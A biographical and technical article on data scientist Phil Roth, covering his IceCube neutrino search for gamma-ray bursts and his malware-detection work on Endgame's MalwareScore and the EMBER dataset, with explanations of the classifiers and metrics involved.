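# Phil Roth: from physics to security data science at Endgame and Elastic

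## Roth's career and his doctoral search for neutrinos

Phil Roth is a data scientist who uses machine learning to detect malware (software written to do harm). He worked on MalwareScore, the malware detector at Endgame and Elastic, and on EMBER, a malware dataset he built with Hyrum Anderson. He began his career in physics. For his doctorate, he searched ten months of data from a detector under the South Pole for neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts and found none.

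### Career

The Org's *Phil Roth*, a page on a site that collects professional profiles, gives the fullest outline of his career but is also the weakest source for it. It lists a bachelor's degree in physics from Penn State (2000–2004) and a doctorate in physics from the University of Maryland (2004–2009). It then lists his jobs without dates: research scientist at User Systems, a small radar firm; senior data scientist at Endgame, a security company; principal data scientist at Elastic, which bought Endgame in 2019; and positions at Interos and then CrowdStrike, where he contributed to the EMBER2024 dataset.

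A library catalogue confirms the end of the doctorate. It lists Roth's 2009 thesis, *A Search for Muon Neutrinos from Gamma-Ray Bursts*, with Kara Hoffman as a contributor, and Maryland's repository names her as the adviser. The profile site is the only source for the Penn State years and for 2004 as the start of the doctorate.

Roth had probably started his radar job at User Systems in Crofton, Maryland, by July 2010, and he was still there in July 2012. *Detection and mitigation of ionospheric stripes in PALSAR data* (Roth, Huxtable and colleagues, 2012) lists the firm as his affiliation. Three of his four co-authors on that conference paper had also worked with him on *Simulating and mitigating ionospheric effects in synthetic aperture radar* (Roth, Huxtable and colleagues, 2010), which was presented at a conference in Honolulu. The Org lists a 2013 Coursera certificate in "Introduction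 to Data Science", which may mark his change of field, but no source dates his arrival at Endgame.

User Systems researched synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes a moving antenna collects into one sharp image. The company worked for government and industry, according to Inknowvation, an online company database. Roth wrote the software that turns raw echoes into images. The 2012 paper deals with a satellite archive of more than two million scenes, thousands of them streaked by disturbances in the upper atmosphere. People were finding the streaks by eye. Roth and his colleagues proposed filters to detect them by their spatial frequencies, and thought the method could eventually run automatically.

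The A. Philip Roth named on the thesis and the radar papers is almost certainly the Phil Roth of Endgame. Erik Strahler, a Wisconsin doctoral student who studied the same bursts, thanks "Phil Roth" as a collaborator in *Searches for Neutrinos from Gamma Ray Bursts* (2009) and lists the Maryland thesis in his bibliography under "A. Roth". The 2012 paper and Phil Roth's profile both list User Systems as his employer. AI Council's *Phil Roth*, a conference biography from his Endgame years, mentions the physics doctorate, the South Pole detector and image processing for "a small defense contractor".

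### What the detector sees

A neutrino is a subatomic particle that passes through almost everything, which makes it hard to detect. It has no electric charge, so magnetic fields do not bend its path, and its direction of travel points back to its source. IceCube, a detector built to catch a few neutrinos, consists of light sensors in glass spheres, 60 to a cable, frozen into the ice at depths of 1,450 to 2,450 metres. Occasionally a neutrino hits an atomic nucleus in or near the ice and produces a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The muon travels faster than light does in ice and gives off a cone of faint light. Software uses the times at which this light reaches each sensor to reconstruct the muon's track and estimate roughly where the neutrino came from.

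The finished detector has 86 cables, or strings. Roth's data came from the 22 that were running between May 2007 and April 2008.

Gamma-ray bursts are brief flashes of very energetic light that satellites record a few times a day, from all over the sky. In the leading explanation, the fireball model, matter falling onto a newborn black hole drives out a jet at nearly the speed of light, and shock waves inside the jet accelerate electrons, which emit the gamma rays. If the shocks also accelerate protons, some of those protons should collide with the gamma rays and create short-lived particles called pions. Charged pions decay into muons and muon neutrinos, so a burst of neutrinos should accompany the gamma rays.

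Physicists cared about this because they had long wondered what accelerates cosmic rays, charged particles from space that can reach Earth with energies above 10^20 electronvolts. Magnetic fields scramble the particles' directions on the way, so physicists couldn't trace them back to their source. Kevin Meagher, a later student of Hoffman's, argues in *Limits on Neutrino Emission from Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2012) that bursts put out about the right total power to be the source, and that only collisions involving protons and similar particles make neutrinos. A neutrino arriving together with a burst would therefore be strong evidence that bursts accelerate protons.

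But cosmic rays also produce enormous numbers of muons when they strike the atmosphere above the detector. The standard way to exclude these is to look for muons travelling upwards through the ice. No muon can cross the whole Earth, while a neutrino can, so an upward muon must come from a neutrino that entered on the far side of the planet. However, the software reconstructs a small fraction of downward muons as upward ones, and two muons passing in quick succession can look like a single upward track. Downward muons are so numerous that these errors still outnumber real neutrinos by several orders of magnitude after the first round of filtering. Genuine neutrinos made in the atmosphere are a second background, which no filter on track quality can remove.

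### The search and its result

Roth ran two searches, one for each half of the sky. In the north, where the Earth blocks most muons, he stacked 41 bursts, adding up their events as if they came from one source. This search was binned, meaning an event counted only if it fell inside a set angle and time window around a burst. In the south, where muons come straight down onto the detector, he searched 40 bursts one at a time with a method that weights events instead of accepting or rejecting them.

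In the northern search, satellites supplied the time of each burst to within seconds, and the gamma-ray phases of all 41 bursts added up to roughly 80 minutes out of ten months. Almost no background events would occur by chance in so short a time and so small a patch of sky, so Roth could call the search "effectively background free". The search was also blind, meaning he fixed the method before looking at the data from the bursts.

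Neither search found a significant excess. For the northern bursts, *A Search for Muon Neutrinos from Gamma-Ray Bursts* sets a 90% confidence upper limit of 6.52 × 10^-3 erg per square centimetre on the neutrino fluence (the energy arriving per unit area over the full duration of the bursts). The limit applies to energies between 87.9 trillion and 10.4 quadrillion electronvolts.

The IceCube Collaboration published its own analysis of the same 41 bursts, with P. Roth of Maryland among the authors. Abbasi, Abdou and colleagues (2009), in *Search for muon neutrinos from Gamma-Ray Bursts with the IceCube neutrino telescope*, calculated a neutrino spectrum for each burst from its measured gamma rays. They expected a total of 0.062 events from all 41 bursts after the first filter. A null result was therefore likely even if the model was exactly right, because the detector had only 22 strings.

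### The classifier, step by step

In the collaboration's paper, Abbasi and colleagues analysed the bursts in two ways. For the binned analysis, they used machine learning to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes. The classes were signal (muons from burst neutrinos) and background (everything else).

A classifier needs examples of both signal and background. For background, the physicists used 268.9 days of real data recorded away from the bursts. Strahler explains in an appendix on the technique that this is possible because the signal from bursts can only arrive at known times, so data from all other times is known to be free of it. For signal, they used simulated examples, since nobody had ever seen a neutrino from a burst.

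The input for each event was a list of numbers, including the direction of the track and the uncertainty on that direction. Others measured how well the track fitted the light, how much better it fitted than a downward track would, and how many photons arrived on time, without having scattered in the ice. Another came from splitting the event's light into an earlier and a later half and fitting a track to each, which is a good way to detect two muons mistaken for one.

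The classifier was a support vector machine. In its simplest form it separates the two classes with a flat surface, w·x + b = 0, where x is the list of numbers for an event and training sets w and b. Many surfaces may separate the examples, and training picks the one with the widest gap on either side. Real classes overlap, so some examples will end up on the wrong side. The procedure therefore minimises

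½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

where a small ‖w‖ means a wide gap, ξᵢ measures how badly example i violates it, and C sets the price of such violations. To get a curved boundary instead of a flat one, the machine replaces the products between pairs of events with a function called a kernel. Abbasi and colleagues used a radial basis function, which depends only on the distance between two events, so that a new event gets its score according to which training examples it lies close to.

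The physicists chose the settings, including C and the kernel width, by trying a coarse grid of values and then a finer one. They judged each combination by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. This guards against settings that work well only on the examples used for training.

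The output is a score for each event, and the collaboration set the threshold for keeping an event at 0.25. They chose the value that would let them detect the weakest possible neutrino signal at five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, in half of all cases. They then drew a circle around each burst, sized to keep three quarters of the signal that had passed the threshold.

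The detection rate of such a selection is the share of wanted items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwanted items it flags by mistake. The neutrino search had a detection rate of 37%, or 0.023 of 0.062 expected events. It kept 4.7 of about 770 million background events, a false positive rate of around six in a billion. These figures appear to include the effect of the circles around the bursts as well as the threshold. If so, the threshold alone kept about half of the signal, and the classifier accounts for only part of the low false positive rate. The 770 million may also be too high, because the event rate quoted elsewhere in the paper, 3.3 per second, would give only about 77 million events over the same period. The false positive rate would then be nearer six in a hundred million, which is still very low.

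Giving up almost two thirds of the signal was reasonable because background events far outnumbered signal events. Even a false positive rate of one in a million, which would be excellent in most applications, would have let through about 770 background events. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of signal kept and the false positive rate, so the right setting depends on how rare the wanted items are and how serious a mistake would be.

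### The published limit

The classifier did not produce the collaboration's headline result. Their other method, an unbinned likelihood, began with fixed cuts on much the same quantities, which left 4,846 events over the 268.9 days and 53% of the signal. It then threw nothing more away. For every remaining event it compared the probability of such a direction, time and energy under the signal hypothesis, S, with the probability under background, B, and it looked for the number of signal events n that maximises

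−n + Σ ln(1 + nS / n_b B)

where n_b is the number of background events expected. An event just outside a circle thus still counts for something, and an energetic one dead on target counts for a lot.

To have a 50% chance of a five-sigma discovery, the binned search needed a signal about 1.8 times as strong as the likelihood method did. Abbasi and colleagues attributed the likelihood method's advantage partly to its explicit use of energy and partly to giving more weight to bursts from which they expected more neutrinos. They therefore used the likelihood method to set their limits. For the gamma-ray phase, the best estimate of n was zero, which gave an upper limit of 3.7 × 10^-3 erg per square centimetre. This limit is 72 times the predicted level, too weak to test the model. They also ran the binned search on this phase, and again no events remained.

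It took a bigger detector to make a null result informative. With 40 strings and 117 bursts, Meagher lowered the limit to 82% of the prediction, and he thanks Roth for "countless discussions" on how to carry out the analysis. A decade later the collaboration had still found no neutrinos that it could link to a burst. Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found in *Searches for Neutrinos from Gamma-Ray Bursts using the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* that the gamma-ray phase of bursts accounts for at most about 1% of the high-energy neutrinos that reach IceCube from space.

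### Whose classifier was it?

Roth probably did the search that used a support vector machine, though this is an inference. The 2009 paper by Abbasi and colleagues lists more than 200 authors alphabetically, without describing their individual contributions. According to AI Council, Roth used "a machine learning algorithm" with IceCube to look for neutrinos during his doctorate. His thesis abstract describes a binned, stacked search of 41 northern bursts, which matches the search that used the support vector machine in the collaboration's paper. Strahler's thesis covers the likelihood method.

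However, Roth's abstract does not mention a classifier, and Strahler knew support vector machines well enough to write an appendix on them, with a worked example from an older detector. The upper limits are suggestive at most. Roth's limit is about 1.8 times the published one, and the less sensitive method would be expected to give a higher limit. The paper also reports a factor of 1.8, but for discoveries rather than upper limits, so the agreement may be luck.

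### From muons to malware

The same vocabulary applies to Roth's next work, on malware. Malware is malicious software, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Other software is called benign. A malware classifier sorts files into malicious and benign, much as the neutrino classifier sorted tracks into signal and background. Its detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign files it wrongly flags. Changing the threshold on its score again trades one rate against the other.

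The files in question are mostly Portable Executable (PE) files, the format Windows uses for programs and the shared libraries they load. Static detection means judging such a file from its contents alone, rather than running it somewhere safe and watching what it does, so that a verdict can come before the program does any damage. Here too, the false alarms come from the larger class, the benign files. On a computer with 100,000 benign PE files, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would mean a hundred false alarms, each for a working program that somebody may need.

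## MalwareScore, the malware detector at Endgame and Elastic

Endgame, where Roth began working on this problem, sold endpoint security software, which runs on an organisation's laptops, desktops and servers, blocks attacks and records activity for security staff to investigate. The company was founded in 2008 and based in Arlington, Virginia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elastic acquires endpoint security firm Endgame for $234M* (2019). It sold to large businesses and the US military, and Endgame (2016) reported an $18.8 million deal with the Air Force's Cyber Protection Teams.

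MalwareScore was the part of the product that checked files for malware, while other parts monitored running programs for suspicious behaviour. MalwareScore used a classifier, so it could flag malware that nobody had catalogued. Traditional antivirus relies heavily on signatures, which are patterns that analysts take from known malware, and a small change to a file can be enough to evade one.

### Roth's role

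The Org's profile says Roth led the development of MalwareScore, but the abstract of his undated conference talk, *Engineering Lessons Learned by Data Scientists in Growing MalwareScore from Kaggle Competition*, credits "a small team of data scientists" with the original data pipeline and names no leader. The biography beside it says his work ranged from "tuning a machine learning algorithm to best identify malware" to building a tool for exploring HTTP request data. Malware often contacts its operators through HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and other programs send to web servers, so analysts search them for signs of an intrusion.

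It is safest to say that Roth worked on the classifier and presented MalwareScore in public. The only source for his claim to have led the project is the profile site.

He joined Endgame sometime after July 2012. By 21 May 2018 he was a senior data scientist there, according to the notes to Cyentia's *Episode 9* (2018), a security podcast on which he was the guest. His talk goes back to code from 2015, so he may have joined by then, but it is unclear from the abstract who wrote that code.

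### From competition code to product

According to Roth, MalwareScore began in 2015 as code for a competition on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a given dataset. It then became a "brittle proof of concept", and finally a production model on customers' workstations. Kaggle competitors get a fixed set of labeled examples and are judged only on their predictions, whereas a commercial detector has to handle new files every day and uncertain labels without noticeably slowing customers' computers.

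Endgame was applying machine learning to malware before 2015. SiliconANGLE's *Endgame gets piggish with malware data samples at Black Hat* (2013) describes some 20 million samples, nearly 9.5 terabytes, which the company had received over 30 months and analysed for features a classifier could use. It is unclear whether any of that work contributed to MalwareScore.

Roth's abstract mentions "many problems as the data scaled" without listing them. *The Making Of Endgame MalwareScore® For Mac*, an unsigned Elastic post about extending the detector from Windows to Macs, gives some examples. Much of the pipeline ran on SQL databases, which made searches fast but made changes in the data format hard to handle. The team had designed the tables for PE files, with one label per file. Mac programs can come as "fat" files, which bundle several programs into one, and one program in the bundle can be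 malicious while another is benign. The team rebuilt the tables, rather than patching them, so that they could add more file types later. They then had to move all the existing data across, a "very long and painful process" with deadlines approaching.

This illustrates the trade-off in Roth's talk between developing a pipeline quickly and making it easy to maintain. A team can release a Windows detector sooner if it designs its tables for PE files, but it will have more work to do when it adds another file type. The quick version may still be the right choice for a small team that doesn't yet know whether its prototype will become a product.

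Roth also stressed "defining interfaces between research and engineering" for handing off finished projects. An interface here is an agreement about what one side delivers and what the other can rely on. Endgame's file parsers, the programs that read a file's structure and contents, suggest why this matters, though the example is not Roth's. The researchers began with an existing open-source parser, and the company later wrote a much faster one to ship to customers. If the two parsers calculate even one feature differently, the classifier receives numbers on a customer's machine that mean something different from the numbers it was trained on. It will still produce a score without crashing, so the fault can go unnoticed for a long time. A written definition of each feature, with test files for which both parsers must produce the same values, prevents this.

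### How such a detector works

The work starts with collecting files. Large antivirus vendors receive millions a day from their customers' machines and have to decide how much effort to spend on each, according to The Next Wave (2024), a US government technology journal. Another source is VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products and reports each verdict. Endgame counted 2.7 million PE files there in three days, compared with 94,000 Mac programs.

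Each file then needs a label. For that count, Endgame called a file malicious if at least five products detected it, a rule it described in the post as imperfect but good enough for a rough comparison. By this measure, 46% of the PE files were malicious, compared with only 1.5% of the Mac files, or about 1,400. Endgame also warned against taking everything from VirusTotal, because the files submitted there are a biased sample of those on real computers. Its suggested remedies included adding files from a fresh macOS installation, open-source software and customer data, but these sources mostly add benign files, and the team lacked malicious Mac files.

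Next, a parser turns each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that the classifier takes as input. A naive search for fat Mac files to parse also collects many useless files, because programs often identify a file's type by its first few bytes, and fat Mac files start with the same four bytes as compiled Java files.

Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. When one class is much rarer than the other, data scientists often give the classes different weights, so that training minimises

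Σ w(yᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the feature vector of file i, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the classifier's score, ℓ the penalty for a wrong score and w(yᵢ) the weight of the file's class. If 1.5% of the training files were malicious, each would need about 66 times the weight of a benign file for the two classes to count equally. Endgame tried equal balance for the Mac detector and found that it worked poorly. A search over many weights favoured putting much more on the benign files, and the detection rate stayed high. That fits the economics of the product, since false alarms are what customers notice first.

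The company also has to choose the threshold t for the classifier's score. A common method is to score many benign files that were not used in training and set t so that only a tolerable share of them, say one in a thousand, scores above it. Customers may reasonably want different thresholds. A bank that runs a short list of approved programs can accept a lower one than a software firm that compiles new programs all day. Endgame offered at least one setting called "Aggressive", presumably a lower threshold, and on VirusTotal its engine reported a confidence category with each detection (Endgame, 2017).

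Before release, the company tests the new version for detection, false alarms and speed. Then it ships the model to customers and starts again with newer files. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, Raff and Nicholas (2020) argue that malware poses unusual difficulties at every stage of this process, from collecting data to evaluating the result, and that this is one reason progress has often been slow.

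### Concept drift

Concept drift is the constant change in software and malware that makes a trained classifier less accurate over time. By contrast, a classifier trained on one year's muons at the South Pole would work on the next year's, because the muons that arrived in 2008 looked like those of 2007.

Training captures the relation between features and labels, P(x, y), at one time, but the detector has to work on later files, for which that relation has changed. Some of the change is innocent, because developers adopt new tools and their benign programs start to look unlike anything in the training data. The rest is deliberate, because malware authors can test their files against antivirus products and alter them until they pass. With a fixed threshold, this drift can make new malware score too low and get through, and new benign software score too high and set off false alarms.

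In a 2018 blog post, now on the website of Endgame's buyer, Elastic, as *Introducing Ember*, Roth wrote that defenders have to train a model at some point in time on whatever they know, but the goal is to judge files that nobody has seen yet, while attackers are "actively searching for samples that fool your model". (Plushcap's index of company blogs lists him as the author of *Introducing Ember*.) He concluded that researchers should test a classifier on files newer than its training data. If they divide old and new files at random between training and testing, the classifier can learn from files newer than those it is tested on, and its results look better than they would in use.

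The remedy is to retrain on recent files. Roth's talk describes MalwareScore as "frequently updated", and the summary of his 2020 webinar says that Elastic retrained it regularly, but neither gives an interval. Richard Harang, another security data scientist, suggested in slides for a 2019 conference that old data might not be worth using at all. However, old malware continues to circulate, and a detector trained without it may miss it.

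### Independent tests

The first outside result came from SE Labs, a British testing firm. In December 2016, Endgame announced that MalwareScore had scored 100% in SE Labs' test with no false positives. The announcement doesn't include the number of files tested, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. VirusTotal added the engine to its service on 9 February 2017 and cited SE Labs' review as meeting its policy for new scanners (VirusTotal, 2017).

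In the *Business Security Test March-April 2018* (2018) by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing lab, Endgame's product stopped 99.3% of 1,470 recent malware samples, missing about ten. Four of the 16 products stopped everything, and the weakest stopped 95.9%. In a second test, Endgame blocked 610 of 620 malicious web addresses and similar threats. It raised no false alarms on common business software, but its false-alarm rate on less common software was "High", the second-worst rating that any product received. Endgame had chosen the "Aggressive" threshold for the test, which would be expected to produce a high detection rate and extra false alarms. By August, its false-alarm rate on less common software had fallen to "Very low", according to AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test Enterprise August 2018* (2018).

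These figures are for the whole product. AV-Comparatives runs any sample that the initial scan misses, which gives the behavioural defences a chance to stop it. MalwareScore alone may therefore have caught fewer. Small gaps between products also mean little, because with 1,470 samples the difference between 99.3% and 99.5% is three files.

MalwareScore was still in use after Roth left Elastic. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), Elastic was the only one of 16 products to stop all 1,000 malware samples, again with the threshold on "aggressive". It also blocked all 200 cases in the web-based test, with six false alarms. AV-Comparatives again rated its false alarms on uncommon software "High", which in 2026 meant 31 to 65 files. If the malware samples are representative, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

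### Elastic buys Endgame

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine for large datasets. Many security teams use it to search their logs, and Endgame's product already stored its alerts in it. Elastic wrote in *Welcome Endgame* that it wanted to combine its log-searching tools with software that protects the machines themselves.

The two companies signed the agreement on 5 June 2019, according to LexBlog (2019). Elastic was legally a Dutch company, and the deal needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment. Elastic (2019) announced on 8 October that the deal was complete, at a total price of $234 million. Elastic paid mostly with about 2.2 million of its own shares and by taking over Endgame's stock options. It paid the rest, about $27 million, in cash, of which $20 million repaid Endgame's bank debt and $7 million covered the costs of the deal and other items.

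A week later Elastic (2019) launched Elastic Endpoint Security, based on Endgame's technology, and stopped charging separately for each protected machine. In August 2020, Elastic (2020) made malware prevention for Windows and macOS free.

The main public record of Roth's work as a principal data scientist at Elastic is a 2020 webinar he hosted, *Stop attacks with Elastic's signatureless anti-malware model*. It covered the history of MalwareScore, how the detector distinguishes malicious files from benign ones, and EMBER.

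### Roth's views on machine learning in security

The summaries of the webinar and the Cyentia podcast list topics rather than opinions, so this account of Roth's views relies mostly on his talk abstract and the 2018 post. In the post he argued that public benchmark datasets had helped machine learning advance in areas such as speech recognition and image labelling, and that security had too few of them. Security companies have plenty of data, but they can't simply publish it because it often contains personal information, details of sensitive networks or intellectual property.

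In 2018, Roth said that newer methods, neural networks that read raw files, had not yet matched classifiers built from decision trees, which rely on features that people design. He also thought there were "many easy ways" to improve a tree-based classifier, such as better features and settings.

Roth advised readers not to use the research model released with EMBER as their antivirus, because nobody had optimised it or was constantly updating it, and it performed worse than most commercial systems. His colleague Hyrum Anderson, Endgame's technical director of data science, wrote in the summary of a 2017 conference talk that simple malware classifiers are easy to code, and that what separates them from a product has "less to do with your model, and more to do with your data" (Anderson, 2017).

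## EMBER, the malware dataset built with Hyrum Anderson

In April 2018, Roth and Hyrum Anderson released EMBER, short for Endgame Malware BEnchmark for Research. It contained descriptions of 1.1 million PE files, code for describing other files the same way, and a trained classifier for other researchers to beat. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) called it the first large public dataset for malware detection that they knew of. Such a dataset must include benign files, which are harder to publish than malicious ones.

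Anderson directed data science at Endgame. Cisco's staff biography, *Hyrum Anderson*, lists his Endgame title as chief scientist. Like Roth, he came from another field. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Washington, with an emphasis on signal processing, and worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the security firm Mandiant before Endgame. Later he founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and became chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought.

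The paper lists Anderson first and doesn't describe each author's contribution. A terminal listing in Endgame's original instructions for the dataset shows the finished files on the computer of a user called "proth", so Roth probably put together at least the final release. The notes to his podcast interview with Cyentia a month later also describe EMBER as data that "Phil released".

### Why there was no public dataset

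One of the three reasons Anderson and Roth gave was legal. Several websites share malware freely, but copyright protects most benign programs, and VirusTotal's paying customers are not allowed to share the files they download.

Labels were another obstacle, because even a trained analyst may need a long time to decide whether a program is malicious, while almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat. Antivirus products can label programs automatically, but VirusTotal restricts the publication of their individual verdicts.

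The last reason was that a large public collection of working malware would be dangerous, because it would attract machine-learning researchers who had never handled malware and might not know to isolate it from their other systems. Sophos (2020), a security company that later released a larger dataset, described much the same obstacles and called EMBER "an initial step".

Earlier projects had therefore withheld some of what others needed to check their work. The 1,447 benign files used for PE-Miner, a 2009 detector, were never published, nor were many of its 189 features. Microsoft published about 20,000 malware samples for a 2015 competition, but no benign files. Adobe released a free classifier without its training data, and critics suspected that it had mostly learned to distinguish Windows's own files from everything else, because most of its benign examples were Windows files. When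 Anderson and Roth ran it on EMBER's test files, it flagged 53% of the benign ones as malicious, though they noted that the classifier's age could also explain this.

Roth and Anderson published data about the files instead of the files themselves. For each file, EMBER has a label, the month the file was first seen, a set of features, and a SHA-256 hash, which is a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents and in practice unique to it. The features can't be run, so they can't infect a computer, and they don't reproduce anyone's program. The label is a single verdict rather than a table of what each antivirus product reported. Readable text inside the files appears only as statistics, because text in benign files could contain private information.

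Leaving the files out of EMBER limited which models people could try. Anyone could train a classifier on EMBER's features, but a neural network that reads raw files needs the files. Researchers with access to VirusTotal could use the hashes to find them there, and some evidently obtained them. At a 2019 conference, a team from the security firm FireEye presented a tool trained on text from EMBER's 400,000 malicious files, according to the programme of CAMLIS (2019). The team had extracted 3.1 billion pieces of text, none of which are in EMBER.

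### Files and labels

Of the 900,000 training files, 300,000 are malicious, 300,000 are benign and 300,000 are unlabelled. The unlabelled files are for research on methods that can learn from unlabelled examples. The 200,000 test files are half malicious and half benign.

Anderson and Roth split the files by time. The test files first appeared in November and December 2017, and the training files appeared earlier. Over 95% of all the files date from 2017, according to *EMBERSim* (2023), a project that extended the dataset. A few are much older.

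Anderson and Roth labeled files using VirusTotal. They called a file benign if no antivirus product detected it at the time of collection, and malicious if more than 40 did. They admitted that this made EMBER "a relatively 'easy' dataset". Detectors struggle with files that, for example, 15 products flag and 55 pass, but these rules left such files unlabeled. Endgame had required only five detections for its rough count of malware on VirusTotal.

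The strict rule makes the malicious labels trustworthy, since 40 products are unlikely to be wrong together. The benign labels are less certain, because new malware that every product missed would be labeled benign, and a classifier that detected it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

### From a file to 2,351 numbers

EMBER describes each file with eight groups of features. Five require a parser, for which Anderson and Roth used the open-source library LIEF. The other three (the two histograms and the text statistics) treat the file as a sequence of bytes and would work on any format. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (Connors and Sarkar, 2022) lists how many numbers each group contributes to the feature vector.

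| Group | What it records | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| General information | File size, counts of imported and exported functions, presence of a signature and other parts | 10 |
| Header | Target machine, timestamp, versions of the tools that built the file | 62 |
| Imported functions | Functions the program takes from shared libraries | 1,280 |
| Exported functions | Functions the file offers to other programs | 128 |
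| Sections | Name, size and entropy of each block of code or data | 255 |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs | 256 |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in orderly and in random-looking stretches | 256 |
| Strings | Statistics on readable text, including counts of web addresses and file paths | 104 |
| **Total** | | **2,351** |

Entropy measures how random a stretch of bytes looks, and is high for compressed or encrypted data. EMBER's code calculates the byte-entropy histogram by moving a 2,048-byte window along the file in steps of 1,024 bytes. It measures the entropy in each window and counts the bytes in a grid of 16 entropy levels by 16 ranges of byte values.

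The first record in the training data, which Endgame printed in its instructions, describes a benign file of about 3.1 million bytes from December 2006. About 96% of the counts in its byte-entropy histogram are at the highest entropy level, so most of the file is probably compressed, as in an installer. The file imports 156 functions from nine libraries and exports none.

A program's imported functions hint at what it can do, such as deleting files or opening windows on the screen, but they don't fit easily into a fixed-length vector. Loi, Borile and Ucci (2021) point out in *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* that there may be millions of different function names. Each file uses only a few, so a vector with a place for every name would be enormous and almost entirely zeros.

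EMBER's code solves this with feature hashing, which assigns any number of names to a fixed number of places, called bins. For example, the installer-like file imports CreateFileMappingA, a function for accessing a file as if it were in memory, from the library KERNEL32.dll. The code joins the two names into one string, kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA. A hash function then turns the string into a positive or negative whole number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. EMBER uses *FeatureHasher* from the Python library scikit-learn, and its hash function is MurmurHash3.

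The code ignores the sign and divides the number by 1,024. The remainder, between 0 and 1,023, is the bin. The sign determines whether the code adds 1 to that bin or subtracts 1. If the hash were −5,000,000, say, the remainder would be 832, and the code would subtract 1 from bin 832. After it has done this for every imported function, the value in bin i is

φᵢ = Σ ξ(j) xⱼ, summed over all names j with h(j) = i

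where xⱼ is 1 if the file imports function j and 0 otherwise, h(j) is the bin for that name and ξ(j) is its sign. The code also hashes the names of the libraries into 256 bins of their own, which brings the group to 1,280 numbers.

Different names can land in the same bin. With 156 names and 1,024 bins, about 12 pairs should collide (156 × 155 / 2 / 1,024). The signs reduce the resulting error, because colliding names are as likely to cancel as to add up. In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that with random signs, the errors in comparing two hashed vectors average out to zero and shrink as the number of bins grows. In a test on spam, they hashed 40 million different words into about 4 million bins with no visible loss of accuracy.

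A more practical drawback is that nobody can tell from a bin which function made a file look suspicious. Loi and colleagues replaced the hashed imports with the 151 most common ones, each in its own position. On EMBER's second set of files, this lowered the detection rate from 86.8% to 86.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the thousands of rarer names had added little.

### LightGBM and MalConv

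The classifier released with EMBER was a set of decision trees trained with LightGBM, an open-source library. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the feature vector, such as whether the file is larger than a certain size. The tests lead to one of 31 end points, or leaves, and each leaf has a value. LightGBM builds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. With 100 trees, the total for a file x is

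F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₁₀₀(x)

and the score is 1 / (1 + e^−F(x)), which lies between 0 and 1.

Anderson and Roth trained a LightGBM model with all settings at their defaults and compared it with MalConv, a neural network that Edward Raff and colleagues published in 2017. MalConv reads the raw bytes of a file and learns from them which patterns matter. Endgame had the original files, so Anderson and Roth could train MalConv on them.

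| | LightGBM | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,351 features | Raw bytes |
| Adjustable parameters | Fewer than 10,000 | About 1 million |
| Training time | 3 hours on a 2015 laptop | 10 days on two graphics processors |
| ROC AUC | 0.99911 | 0.99821 |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | About 93% | 92.2% |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives | 98.2% | 97.3% |

The laptop also needed 20 hours to turn the features into vectors before training could start.

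ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. LightGBM scored the benign file higher in about one pair in 1,100, and MalConv did so in about one in 560.

At the stricter threshold, the gap between LightGBM and MalConv is only 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 800 of the 100,000 malicious test files. With so many files, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which ones were chosen. The training is a bigger source of doubt. Anderson and Roth reported one run of each model, and they had to train MalConv on smaller batches of files than its developers had used because their graphics processors lacked the memory. A second run or another year's files might have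 narrowed the gap or reversed it. But they hadn't tuned LightGBM, and doing so might have widened the gap.

The experiment shows that in 2018 a model trained on an ordinary laptop with well-chosen features could match a neural network that needed much more computing power on this dataset. It doesn't show that trees are better than neural networks for detecting malware, because the two models differed in their input as well as their design. Connors and Sarkar later gave both kinds of model the same EMBER features. Their small neural network classified 95.2% of the files correctly, compared with 93.6% for LightGBM, but its ROC AUC was slightly lower (0.9815 against 0.9845). The choice of model seems to matter less here than the features and the metric used.

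### When malware is rare

On a real network, malware is much rarer than in EMBER's test set. Suppose that an organisation has a million files, of which 100 are malicious. With a detection rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would catch about 93 of the malicious files. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. The share of alerts that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

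where π is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Here it comes to 8.5%, so about 11 out of 12 alerts would be false. On EMBER's test set, the same classifier at the same threshold would be right in 99.9% of its alerts.

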